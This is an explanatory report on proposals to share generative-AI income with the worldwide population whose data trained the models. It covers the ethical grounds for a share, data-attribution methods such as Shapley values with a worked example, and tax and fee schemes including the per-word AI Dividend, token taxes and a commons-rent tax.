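# Sharing AI gains with the worldwide population whose data trained the models

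## Who supplied the data and why they might be owed a share

Generative AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can produce text, pictures and computer code because their developers trained them on enormous collections of things that people had already written, drawn, programmed or said. The material a model learns from, before and after its release, is called training data. The income from the models goes to the companies that sell them. Most of the people behind the training data have received nothing, and many do not know that they supplied any. Economists, philosophers, campaigners, politicians and some AI companies have argued that part of the income should go to these people, or to everyone.

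Here, a data contributor is anyone whose writing, images, code, recordings or conversations a developer used to train a model. The definition deliberately leaves out copyright. It includes novelists as well as someone who answered a question about boiler repair on a forum in 2014.

### How the material enters a model

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar, many facts and the conventions of many kinds of writing, from contracts to recipe blogs. Post-training uses a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of sample answers, people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and exercises with solutions that a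 program can check. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that volume matters most in pre-training, while curated post-training data commands premium prices.

European Union law requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train a model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Much of this comes from the open web. OpenAI used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and also runs its own crawler, a program that visits and copies pages. The company says its crawled material goes back to about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so some contributors posted their work before OpenAI could have asked them about using it.

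AI developers get books, code and pictures from several sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists physical texts the company acquired, material licensed from rights holders, and datasets from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. Images often come with captions or other descriptive text, which lets a model connect what a picture shows with the words for it.

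Users of the finished products also supply data. OpenAI may train on conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless the user opts out. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that the company trains on chats with its Gemini apps. Anthropic used to train on chats only if the user opted in, but in September 2025 it switched to an opt-out default, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

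Paid workers make up a much smaller group. Annotators label examples and rank answers, and OpenAI hired experienced professionals to produce samples of office work. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) notes that public estimates of annotation pay run from about $1 to $50 an hour. These workers have at least received a wage. Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text and images that other models generated. OpenAI made some of GPT-6 Astra's data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. This makes the link to any particular human author less direct, though those models also learned from human work.

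The contributors live almost everywhere. Anthropic chose sources in languages as small as Basque and Breton and included websites from a range of countries. Nobody outside the companies can say how much data came from each country. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, with a lighter rule for small firms. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found 39 published summaries of training data, and no developer had named the specific sites it crawled.

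The leading developers, by contrast, are in two countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and MiniMax are Chinese. MiniMax was the only Chinese company for which the Dublin group could find a summary. Developers are concentrated in these two countries partly because text can be copied for free from anywhere, while the chips, electricity and specialist staff for a large training run cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

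### Three grounds for a share

The most direct argument is that people wrote the text used to make the product, so the seller should pay them as it pays its other suppliers. The recipients would be identifiable authors, photographers, programmers and chatbot users, each paid in proportion to what they supplied. That requires attribution, which means estimating how much of a model's performance or revenue is due to a given part of its training data. It also requires knowing who the author was, and Kandpal and Raffel point out that most web pages have no machine-readable record of that. Where AI companies do pay for material, the money often goes no further than an intermediary. Of 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas catalogued, 7 paid the original creators. Courts are separately deciding whether copyright law already requires companies to pay.

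Paying people by how much they wrote would give most of the money to prolific writers in well-represented languages. Raghavan and Schneier (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data*, argue that generative AI needs varied data, so everyone's material is valuable, including that of people who write little or badly. They add that paying by the word would reward people for writing drivel or having an AI write it.

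A broader ground is that AI draws on common human knowledge. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, by the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), calls this inheritance the global tree of knowledge and divides it into two parts. The first is the historical stock, from prehistoric toolmaking to Boole's logic. The second is the present-day network of teachers, miners, power engineers, taxpayers and researchers without whom no company could build a large model. On this view, all of humanity built the tree, so everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the technology it makes possible. In the 64-country survey behind the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, this was the most popular of the three grounds, chosen by 46% of respondents against 32% for job losses and 13% for unpaid data.

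Some people may not have contributed data. Two billion people have no internet access, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise the cases of fishers, young children and the inhabitants of remote islands. They answer that nobody can separate the contributions person by person, so sharing the benefit with everyone is the best practical way to pay contributors what they are due. This is a good argument for a universal payment as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't show that each individual has earned one. They accept that a fully universal claim may need a further premise, such as humanity's common ownership of natural resources. They also leave open how much each person should get and whether the shares should be equal. The natural form for such a payment is a dividend, which is a regular payment to every member of a defined group from a common source of income, without conditions on how it is spent.

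The third ground is compensation for lost jobs. It applies to workers whom AI displaces, whether or not their data trained a model, and the payment lasts as long as the harm does. It is also less clear who owes the money, since the firm that dismisses a translator is usually a customer of the AI company and may be in another country.

These arguments support separate claims. If a developer had bought all of its model's training data at a fair price, the claim to payment for work would be settled. The translator's claim to compensation would remain, and so would the claim from common knowledge, because the data would still depend on languages, sciences and schools that the sellers did not create alone. A volunteer who wrote hundreds of encyclopedia articles and has a secure job has a strong claim to payment for work but none to compensation. An illustrator who lost commissions to a model trained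 on her pictures could make all three claims, which may be why public argument so often treats them as one.

### Two objections to the claim itself

Copying an essay into a dataset does not take it away from its writer. Economists call such a good non-rival, because one person's use leaves no less for others. One objection to sharing the gains is therefore that contributors have lost nothing that needs repaying. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people who passively enjoy a public good do not generally have to pay for it, even if someone later bills them.

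Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale to sell what they make from it, and that someone who deliberately profits from a joint undertaking should make a fair return to it. This counters the idea that only losses can create debts, but it does less to show that anyone may force a company to pay. Nozick was writing about enforceable obligations, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh grant that philosophers agree far more about what fairness requires than about when others may enforce it. Governments can avoid some of this difficulty because they tax profits without first proving that the taxpayer owes the beneficiaries anything.

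Another reply is factual: the sources do suffer. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, accepts that AI companies leave existing knowledge in place but describes damage to the volunteer systems that maintain it. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with language models because so many were unacceptable, and maintainers of free software face floods of machine-written submissions. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, report that websites used to offer their content in exchange for credit and visitors. As AI services stop sending either, owners are blocking crawlers and restricting access, and the most valuable material is the most likely to disappear from public view. Defenders of the companies can answer that AI gives back, and Williams concedes that it has produced important mathematics,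 while stressing that its sellers want to amass fortunes. On balance the evidence of damage is convincing, but it is a stronger argument for supporting the people who maintain the commons than for paying every contributor.

The other objection is that the companies added most of the value. Anyone can download Common Crawl, but the text alone is not a chatbot. Kandpal and Raffel tried to test this by estimating what it would cost to pay people to write the training text from scratch. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with no time for thinking, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run, and often hundreds of times as much. For GPT-4 the ratio was about 300. The estimates are deliberately low. The same assumptions put the cost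 of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce before printing.

This disposes of the idea that data is a minor ingredient. It does not show that contributors created most of the value, because the cost of remaking a thing can differ greatly from what anyone would pay for it. Much web text would find no buyer at any price. Data, chips and skilled staff are also complements, in that each is worth little without the others, so there is no natural way to say which of them "made" the model. And returns diminish. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite estimates in which performance $P$ grows with the quantity of data $D$ roughly as

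$$P \propto D^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.3 \le \alpha \le 0.5,$$

so that doubling the data improves performance by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.4. Removing one person's writing would change almost nothing, while removing everyone's would leave no model. A contributor's share therefore looks tiny or enormous depending on whether one counts people singly or together.

If every developer can use the same free text, competition may pass much of its value to customers through lower prices. The companies would then keep less of it as economic rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep capital, labour and skill in their present use. Rent is the easiest income to share without discouraging investment, and its size in the AI industry remains uncertain. The objection from compute and engineering is therefore a serious argument about how much the companies should share, but it fails as an argument that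 they should share nothing.

### Five steps and some arithmetic

Any scheme that turns one of these claims into money in someone's hands has to complete five steps:

1. value the contribution, or at least settle how large the common share should be;
2. collect the money from whoever owes it;
3. hold it somewhere safe until it is paid out;
4. divide it between people and countries;
5. deliver it.

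The reason for sharing the gains affects which steps matter most. Payment for work depends heavily on valuing what people contributed. For a return on common knowledge, a political decision can set the total, and the hardest problems are then dividing and delivering the money, because the recipients include people with no internet connection and perhaps no bank account. Borders can interfere at nearly every stage. A government can usually collect only from companies within its legal reach, and it ordinarily spends what it collects on its own residents.

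The world has about 8.3 billion people, so giving each of them one dollar costs about $8.3 billion before delivery costs. One dollar a month comes to roughly $100 billion a year. Schemes can usefully be compared by per-head yield, which is the money a scheme raises in a year divided by the number of people it is meant to cover. A scheme that raises $1 billion a year yields $20 a head in a country of 50 million and 12 cents a head worldwide. If the AI industry reached a trillion dollars of annual revenue, 1% of it would yield $1.20 for each person on Earth. At the wage Kandpal and Raffel assume, ten trillion words would cost about $21 billion to write. That is a very large bill for a company, but shared equally among everyone alive it would be a single payment of about $2.60.

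## Measuring what each group's data contributed

Paying people for their work, unlike paying everyone equally, requires measuring what their data contributed. Attribution methods do this by comparing models trained on different subsets of the data.

### Taking a source away

The most direct method is to train a model on all the data, train it again without one source, and give both versions the same test. The fall in the score is the source's leave-one-out value. This is a sensible estimate of what the developer would lose if that supplier withdrew, but it is a poor way to divide money. If two archives hold the same articles, removing either one changes nothing, so both earn zero even though the model needs one of them. If removing any one of a thousand sources would make the model worthless, each source's leave-one-out value equals the value of the whole model, and paying them all that amount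 would take a thousand times the money available.

*Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) uses a thousand-piece jigsaw, which has value only when complete, to explain the Shapley value, published by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953. If pieces are added one at a time and people are paid for the value each piece adds, only the last piece earns anything, and people will start hiding pieces so they can place the last one. The Shapley value instead averages what each piece adds over every possible order. Each piece comes last equally often, so each earns a thousandth of the total.

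Write $v(S)$ for the performance of a model trained on a set of sources $S$, with $v = 0$ for no data at all, and let $N$ be the full set of $n$ sources. The Shapley value of source $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the performance $i$ adds when the sources in $S$ are already included. The fraction is the proportion of possible orders of adding the sources in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The values always add up to exactly the performance of the complete model.

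### A small language among large ones

Suppose A and B are large collections of text in widely spoken languages and C is a small collection in a language with two million speakers. A model trained on A alone is worth 6, on B alone 6, and on C alone 0, because C has too little text to teach a model to write. A and B together are worth only 8 because they overlap heavily. Adding C to either one gives 9, and all three together are worth 12. C therefore adds 3 to either large collection and 4 to both, since a model already trained on A or B needs only a little text in C's language to serve its speakers. Each row below shows how much each collection adds when the three are added in a particular order.

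| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.83 | 4.83 | 2.33 |

Leave-one-out credits groups A and B with 3 each (12 minus 9) and group C with 4 (12 minus 8). These add up to 10, so 2 of the 12 are not credited to any group.

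If each point is worth $1 million, C's speakers receive $2.33 million under Shapley, or about $1.17 each. Under leave-one-out, with the payments scaled up to use the whole $12 million, they receive $4.8 million, or $2.40 each. They would receive nothing under a rule that paid each source for what it could do alone.

The suppliers of A and B can fairly complain that leave-one-out lowers their shares because they resemble each other, even though one of them had to provide the foundation. C's speakers can fairly object that Shapley counts two orders in which a developer starts from C, which no developer would do. Without those two orders, C averages 3.5 and A and B get 4.25 each. Alliances also change the shares. Bax's version for groups, the Owen value, averages only over the orders in which each coalition's members arrive together. If A and B form a coalition, their combined share rises from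 9.67 to 10 and C's falls to 2.

The choice of test determines the numbers 6, 8 and 12, and it matters at least as much as the formula. On an English exam, C's text is probably worth almost nothing, but on an exam in C's own language it could be worth more than A's or B's. Measuring by revenue would favour languages with paying customers, and C's speakers may be too poor to pay.

### What it costs to compute

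Three sources have only eight possible combinations, including the empty one. Vincent and Hecht (2023), in *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, point out that exact leave-one-out values for $n$ contributions need $n$ retrainings, and exact Shapley values need $2^n$. Exact Shapley values for twenty groups would therefore need 1,048,576 training runs, which would cost about $52 trillion at $50 million a run.

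Researchers approximate the full calculation by sampling some of the orders of arrival, training small models in place of large ones, or using influence functions, which estimate from one finished model how its errors would change if a given example had been missing. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced a way of compressing the influence-function calculation that made it workable for models with billions of parameters and datasets of similar scale, and describes the result as the "initial potential" of a practical system. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) estimates an example's value from the regular way it shrinks as the dataset grows. Its estimates converged on the same answers as sampling, but the tests used a simple statistical classifier on four modest datasets, including film reviews and census records.

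Such shortcuts are probably not accurate enough to base payments on. In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) removed random examples one at a time, retrained, and compared the true change with the influence estimate. The correlation averaged 0.93 for logistic regression, a very simple model, but only 0.24 for a small neural network. It was higher, at 0.79, for the network's 50 most influential examples. Vincent and Hecht also cite work by Anthropic that applied influence functions to language models. A few training passages had large effects, but the behaviours the researchers examined came from many examples together rather than a handful. The legal scholar Matthew Sag concludes that no reliable method can currently trace which works influenced a model's output.

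### Simulated data dividends

Interest in these methods as a basis for payment grew in 2019, after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a "data dividend" that would give residents a share of the wealth made from their data. Bax showed that the Shapley value takes little computation for some simple decision rules. If a program sorts cases into bins and follows the majority in each bin, every example with the same bin and label has the same value, so a few sums give the values of everyone's data, but no such shortcut exists for neural networks.

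Vincent and colleagues simulated how payouts would be divided among data contributors for ten classification tasks, such as predicting income or detecting spam, with training sets of 242 to 420,000 examples. Some examples make a model worse and receive negative scores. Because no one wants to charge contributors, the designer has to convert these scores into payments of zero or more, and the conversion method almost entirely determined who got the money.

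Raising all the scores until the lowest reached zero made payments nearly equal. Paying for the size of an effect whether it helped or hurt, or paying nothing for harmful examples, sharply increased inequality on some tasks. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone gets the same, to 100, when one person gets everything. Some payouts reached about 80, compared with 39.1 for incomes in the United States and 25.9 in Finland. In the income task, with an average payment of $1, a small group earned $25 to $50 each. When payments followed the size of the effect, the median man got 2.5 times as much as the median woman.

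A few people write most product reviews, so even the gentlest rule produced large inequality among reviewers, about the same as paying a flat fee per review. Adding up each reviewer's positive and negative effects before converting them into money nearly removed that inequality, leaving a Gini index of at most 1.6. The study used small classifiers and the paper was a working draft, so the figures don't predict what a chatbot's contributors would earn. But they are good evidence that a technical choice few recipients would notice can decide who gets paid.

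Vincent and Hecht found the same sensitivity in the Shapley approach. A designer can give more weight to what an example adds to a small dataset or to a large one. In their tests on artificial data, the most helpful example was valued at 7.34 points of accuracy under the small-dataset weighting and 0.7 under the large-dataset weighting. They argue against paying individuals by measured merit, because calculating millions of tiny shares may cost more than it is worth. They prefer a simple levy with an equal split, or coalitions that each receive one value for all their members' data and divide the money themselves. Valuing the data of two coalitions takes only four training runs.

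The California Data Dividends Working Group's *Data Dividends Working Paper* had reached a similar position by treating data as a collective good. Vincent and Hecht add that an equal split is also a valuation, which matters a great deal for anyone outside the paying country. If California taxed AI companies and divided the money equally among its residents, it would in effect value every Californian's data at one and everyone else's at zero.

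The case for finer measurement is stronger for data that people have yet to produce, since payment can encourage them to produce more. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) found that tying annotators' pay to the measured value of their work raised their earnings and kept good annotators in the market. But a valuation formula does not always set a good price. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that payments based on leave-one-out or Shapley values give sellers reason to misreport what their data cost them to collect. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) considers a scheme with a fixed budget that contributors can join or leave. Under Shapley payments there may be no stable outcome, because someone always has a reason to change their decision.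 Payments in proportion to leave-one-out value always allow a stable outcome, which achieves roughly half or more of the best possible value if each contributor's costs are small relative to the budget and contributions have diminishing returns. A collection like C, which is worth more combined with other data than alone, does not meet the condition of diminishing returns.

### Reading prices off the training run

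In their 2026 article *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, Weyl and Castro Fernandez accept that the valuation techniques researchers have proposed are impractical. They argue that developers don't need these techniques, because every training run already produces two useful sets of figures. One is the data mixture, the proportions in which a developer blends sources. If good journalism gets more weight than social media comments, the weights show how much more the developer values it. The other is the scaling law, a formula fitted to small training runs that predicts how performance improves with more data and computing power. Developers could use the scaling law to estimate the total to pay for data, and the mixture to divide that total among the sources.

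According to RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), a 2021 memo that circulated among Anthropic's leaders proposed paying data producers a fraction of a model's profits. The memo became public as an exhibit in the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*. No AI company has adopted such a scheme.

The size of the pie is the harder half. The textbook approach pays each input according to how much output responds to it. If performance $P$ grows as $D^{\alpha}$, data's share is

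$$\frac{D}{P}\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial D} = \alpha,$$

so the range of 0.3 to 0.5 given earlier would assign data 30% to 50% of a model's value. That assumes income rises in step with performance, which it need not, since a slightly better model can take most of a market or earn nothing extra. It also brings back the trouble with leave-one-out in another form. The exponents for data, computing power and staff come from separate experiments, and nothing makes them add up to one.

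The best-known scaling law, Chinchilla, gives the prediction error $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens as

$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{p}} + \frac{b}{D^{q}},$$

where $E$ is the error that no amount of scaling removes and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The computing needed is roughly $6ND$. For a fixed computing budget, the error is lowest where a 1% increase in parameters and a 1% increase in data would reduce it equally. Paying by responsiveness would therefore split the credit evenly between data and model size, whatever the data was. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds that the Chinchilla law assumes the model sees each token only once, while in practice developers often go over the same text several times.

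*AI distribution and Shapley value* (Mulligan, 2026) describes using Shapley's method to separate what AI companies contribute from what the public does. In the simplest case, the public supplies data, one company supplies everything else, and neither can make a model alone, so each gets 50%. If chips and engineers count as separate and equally essential players, the public's share drops to a third. If two interchangeable companies compete to use the data, it rises to two-thirds. The public's share therefore depends largely on how many players are counted. Vincent (2026) acknowledges this and uses 50% as a placeholder in a proposal to presume that part of an AI company's income comes from common data unless the company shows otherwise.

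A developer with more free text than it can use keeps adding pages until the next one is worth only the computing power needed to process it, so that page's extra value after computing costs is zero. Prices based on that value would pay for scarce material and give nothing for abundant web text, the source of most of the model's knowledge. Such prices may well be right for new journalism, but they seem perverse as a return on work that people have already done. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas listed data's contribution to production among their open research problems in 2025, and it remains unsolved.

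Mixtures are more certain, because they are facts about what a developer did, but they are still an unreliable guide to value. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, finds that scaling laws offer little precise guidance on dividing a budget between kinds of data, and that some methods rest on the belief that giving a subject more weight improves performance on it. A large weight may therefore reflect a commercial aim or a hunch. The value of one source also depends on the others. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, 2026) measured these interactions and used them to predict which mixtures would be good or bad, and models trained on those mixtures ranked as predicted. A source's share of the mixture doesn't measure how much it helped the other sources, which is most of what C contributes in the worked example.

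Repetition is especially important for small languages. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, a study published by Apple, found that developers can usefully repeat a scarce collection 15 to 20 times within a larger mixture. A language with two million speakers might have a billion tokens of text, which a developer repeats 20 times in a training run of 10 trillion tokens. If the text is counted once, it makes up 0.01% of the mixture, and its speakers would receive $100,000 from a $1 billion pool, or 5 cents each. If every repetition is counted, they would receive about $2 million, or $1 each. The second figure better reflects how the developer used the text, but it is probably too high because the model learns less from each repetition than from the one before.

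The developer is also the only party that knows the mixture of training data. If payments depended on that mixture, the developer would supply the measurements that determined what it owed, and it could pay less by relabelling a source or replacing it with synthetic text. An auditor with access to the training records could catch some of this.

### Languages and countries

Published figures on the languages in training data are old and incomplete. OpenAI put English at 93% of the words in the training data for GPT-3, released in 2020. Meta classified about 90% of the text behind Llama 2, released in 2023, as English, with German the next identified language at 0.17%. Developers have since added much more material in other languages. In Common Crawl, somewhat under half the pages are in English, while Hindi, with around 600 million speakers, accounts for roughly 0.2%. If people were paid by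 volume of text in Common Crawl's proportions, an English speaker would get about 90 times as much as a Hindi speaker.

A developer could, at least in principle, estimate what all the text in a language contributed by training small models with and without it and comparing how well they perform in that language and in others. Automatic tools can identify the language of most pages, and the developer would not need to know who wrote them.

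Data is harder to attribute to countries. A post in English may come from Lagos, Manila or Leeds, and Spanish is an official language in about 20 countries. The web ending .com belongs to no country, and .ai belongs to Anguilla, which would be wrongly credited with the marketing pages of many AI companies. Server location often reflects the price of hosting, and text generated by an older model has no country of origin. Influence functions don't solve this problem, because they connect a model only to documents, and the authors' countries must still be identified. The only workable proxy is a language spoken mostly in one country. Icelandic or Japanese text could stand in for Iceland or Japan with a tolerable error, but no language does the same for Ghana, Jamaica or Singapore.

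### The precision within reach

Paying individuals according to their measured contribution is not feasible for general-purpose models. Random variation between training runs can easily be larger than the effect of one person's writing, and the payer would often not know who wrote a given text. Joe Mullin wrote on Techdirt in June 2026 that developers cannot even list the registered copyrighted works in a training set, which a California bill would require. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against, and some registrations include no public sample of the work. Kandpal and Raffel want authors paid, but they leave the valuation of individual texts in very large datasets to future research.

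Measuring contributions is feasible when the groups are few and large, such as a language, a type of source or the members of a data coalition. Researchers can already fit formulas to a manageable number of small models. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) used 64 models, each with a billion parameters and its own data mixture, and tested the formulas on mixtures left out of the fitting. The results would be rough. In the worked example, C's share ranged from 17% to 40% depending on which defensible rule was used. A range like that can show that a small language deserves more than its share of the word count and give negotiators a starting point, but it cannot settle the final figure.

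No current method can measure how much a country's data contributed, except in the few cases where a language corresponds to a single country. A scheme that sends money to every country will have to divide it according to something governments can measure, such as population or income, as some international funds already do.

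## Taxes and usage fees on AI companies

Taxing AI companies requires something to count, such as words, sales or profits, and legal power over whoever has to pay. It doesn't require knowing whose writing improved a model. Of two detailed proposals, one would charge a flat fee on every word a model generates. The other would tax profits and let companies reduce the bill by documenting where their data came from.

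### A fee on every generated word

*The AI Dividend* (2023), by the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security specialist Bruce Schneier, proposes a dividend modelled on the payments Alaska makes to its residents each year from oil income. Any organisation with more than $10 million in yearly revenue would owe a fee on the output of any generative model trained on public data, paid monthly into a fund at the US Department of Commerce. Every quarter the department would divide the fund equally, keeping at most 1% for administration. The fee would apply when a model first produces the text, even if the company gives the text away. A model would be exempt only if every contributor gave explicit permission for AI use when creating the data.

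*The AI Dividend*, an essay by Schneier and a co-author, proposes a fee on AI companies that would start at $0.001 a word and fund payments to every US resident. Each person is expected to receive a couple of hundred dollars a year. The accompanying policy page limits the payments to adults. Companies that pay the fee would receive a licence to train on public data.

Under Raghavan and Schneier's proposal, only Americans would benefit, even though the data comes from everywhere. They argue that American data is the most valuable for models used in the United States, just as another country's data is the most valuable for models used there. Other countries could charge their own fee on AI used within their borders, as European countries do with value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that foreign sellers also have to collect.

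The claim about value is doubtful. A model that answers an American in English draws on text from Britain, India and Nigeria, and no current method can separate their contributions. Several readers of Schneier's blog made a similar complaint when the essay appeared. A writer on the blog werd.io, in a post also titled *The AI Dividend*, objected to charging where people use the tools rather than where companies take the data. The comparison with VAT is sounder, but it means that the fee raises money in proportion to use. It raises $100 a head in a country where the average resident generates 100,000 words a year and $1 where the average is 1,000, however much of the training data each country's people wrote.

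The fee is also many times what developers charge for their models. They set prices per million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, so $0.001 a word comes to $750 per million tokens. In July 2023 a reader commented under the essay that OpenAI was charging the equivalent of $2 per million output tokens for its cheap model GPT-3.5 and $60 for GPT-4, which made the fee 375 times the price of GPT-3.5 and more than 12 times the price of GPT-4. By the end of 2025 OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5 and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the fee was 75 and 30 times the price. Even a model that sold for $100 per million tokens would cost 8.5 times as much with the fee added.

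Raghavan and Schneier expected part of this objection, and argue that a fee of 100 times the cost of generating text would still leave most uses affordable because people are so much more expensive than models. That is true of a 300-word letter, on which the fee is 30 cents, but not of the way many people now use AI. Someone who generates 2,000 words a day would owe $730 a year, about three times the cost of a $20 monthly subscription. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, write far more than anyone reads, and many models produce long hidden reasoning before they answer.

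The promised dividend also assumes that the fee would not reduce usage. Paying $200 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would take $68 billion, the fee on 68 trillion generated words. At $10 per million tokens, customers would pay about $900 million for that text and $68 billion in fees.

A tax set as a percentage of the price would work better than the AI Dividend's fee per word. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens a provider bills for. A 10% tax on GPT-5's price would be $1 per million tokens, one 750th of the AI Dividend fee. If Americans bought $100 billion of AI services a year, the tax would raise $10 billion, or about $29 per American. If everyone else in the world together bought the same amount, it would raise about $1.25 for each of them. But a percentage tax raises nothing from free chatbots, while the fee per word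 applies to them too.

### A tax on profits from undocumented data

Vincent's proposal from the last section, a presumptive commons-rent tax, falls only on economic rent. In Vincent's example, a highly capable AI system earns $10 billion a year in rent, and the tax authority presumes that 50% of it, $5 billion, came from common data. If the company can show that half of the data contribution behind the model's abilities came from licensed or otherwise fairly obtained sources, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. Vincent doesn't set the rate that applies to this amount, but wants it to rise with the model's measured abilities. At 21%, the US federal rate on company profits, the company would owe $525 million, which is $1.54 for each American or 6 cents for each person on Earth.

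To claim the reduction, the company would file five kinds of evidence:

1. a datasheet that lists the components of its training data;
2. the legal status of each component, for example licensed, in the public domain or produced by the company itself;
3. proof of where each component came from and how the company obtained it;
4. records of how the company used it, including its weight in the mixture, how often training repeated it and what lay behind any synthetic data;
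5. experiments that remove or reweight components to show how much each one contributed to the model's abilities.

Accredited auditors would review the file under rules set by the tax authority, and courts or tribunals would settle disputes. Early versions could sort the evidence into broad tiers instead of calculating an exact score. The presumption gives companies a reason to be open, which existing disclosure laws do not. European law lets a developer describe its data vaguely with little consequence, but under Vincent's tax each undocumented source would leave more of its income taxable.

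The experiments are the weakest part, because the company would run them and they depend on the unreliable attribution methods described earlier. If licensed textbooks made up 5% of a model's training tokens but accounted for half of its score on a science exam, the company would want the auditor to use the second figure, though both could be accurate. Vincent accepts that attribution will always be imperfect and that the scheme fails if the companies come to control the auditors.

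Vincent also suggests rules to prevent tax avoidance. A developer might train on text from an older model and claim the text as its own, so synthetic data would carry the same obligations as the data that trained the older model. A company might license data from its own subsidiary, so these deals would get the scrutiny that tax authorities give to prices charged within a multinational. The tax would apply where a model earns money as well as where the company trained it. Vincent finds a single world fund morally attractive but thinks national or regional funds that collect the money and pass on a share by treaty are more realistic.

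Lower tax for the company does not necessarily mean more money for contributors in general. In the example, documenting half of the data saves up to $525 million at a 21% rate, so the company could spend nearly that much on licences and still save money. The licence fees would go to whoever owns the archives, and most of the large data deals so far have paid nothing to the original creators. Vincent would count a healthy market in licensed data as a success. This makes sense if the debt is for unpaid work, but less so if it is for humanity's common knowledge, because a company that licensed everything would owe almost nothing.

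### Effects on investment and prices

Economists' main worry about taxing AI is that the tax will stop companies from building useful things. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood separate the normal return on an investment, which is the least that investors will accept, from rent, which is any return above that. Suppose investors need 8% to build a data centre. If it would earn 20%, the government can tax away half of the extra 12 points and investors will still build it. If it would earn exactly 8%, a tax of half its return leaves 4%, and nobody will build it.

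A compute tax, a charge on AI chips or on the calculations they perform, falls on both data centres. Korinek and Lockwood think it a poor source of revenue while people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces. They would reconsider in a distant scenario where AI systems own most capital and use much of the output for their own purposes. Brookings' *Future tax policy* likens a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. The economist Pascual Restrepo, in comments that PYMNTS reported, warned that it would also slow drug discovery and weather forecasting and could push AI development out of the United States.

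Some supporters of a compute tax want it to slow automation. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has called it a sensible lever for doing so, according to the Cato Institute (2026). ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) counters that technological change has never led to a lasting fall in the demand for labour, and that governments should retrain workers instead. Irwin and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this is enough. During the first industrial revolution, British wages stagnated for about 40 years while output per worker grew rapidly. Even if the demand for labour eventually recovers, many people could wait most of their working lives for it.

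Irwin and colleagues also point out that a compute tax shrinks as models become more efficient. If a developer halves the calculations needed to write a thousand tokens, it owes half as much compute tax but the same token tax, while the text replaces just as much human work.

Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax AI services that people buy for their own use, and to exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else. A person subscribing to a chatbot would pay the tax, but a hospital using a model to read scans would not. The AI Dividend fee has no such exemption, so it would raise the hospital's costs too. The exemption would probably give up a lot of revenue, since businesses buy much of what AI companies sell.

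A tax on personal use also falls largely on the users. Competing developers that already sell close to cost have little profit to absorb a tax, so they raise their prices by nearly the whole amount. Irwin and colleagues worry that higher prices could shut out people who can barely afford AI. A dividend funded this way would mostly move money from heavy users to light users in the same country. That may be worth doing, but the AI companies would pay little of the tax.

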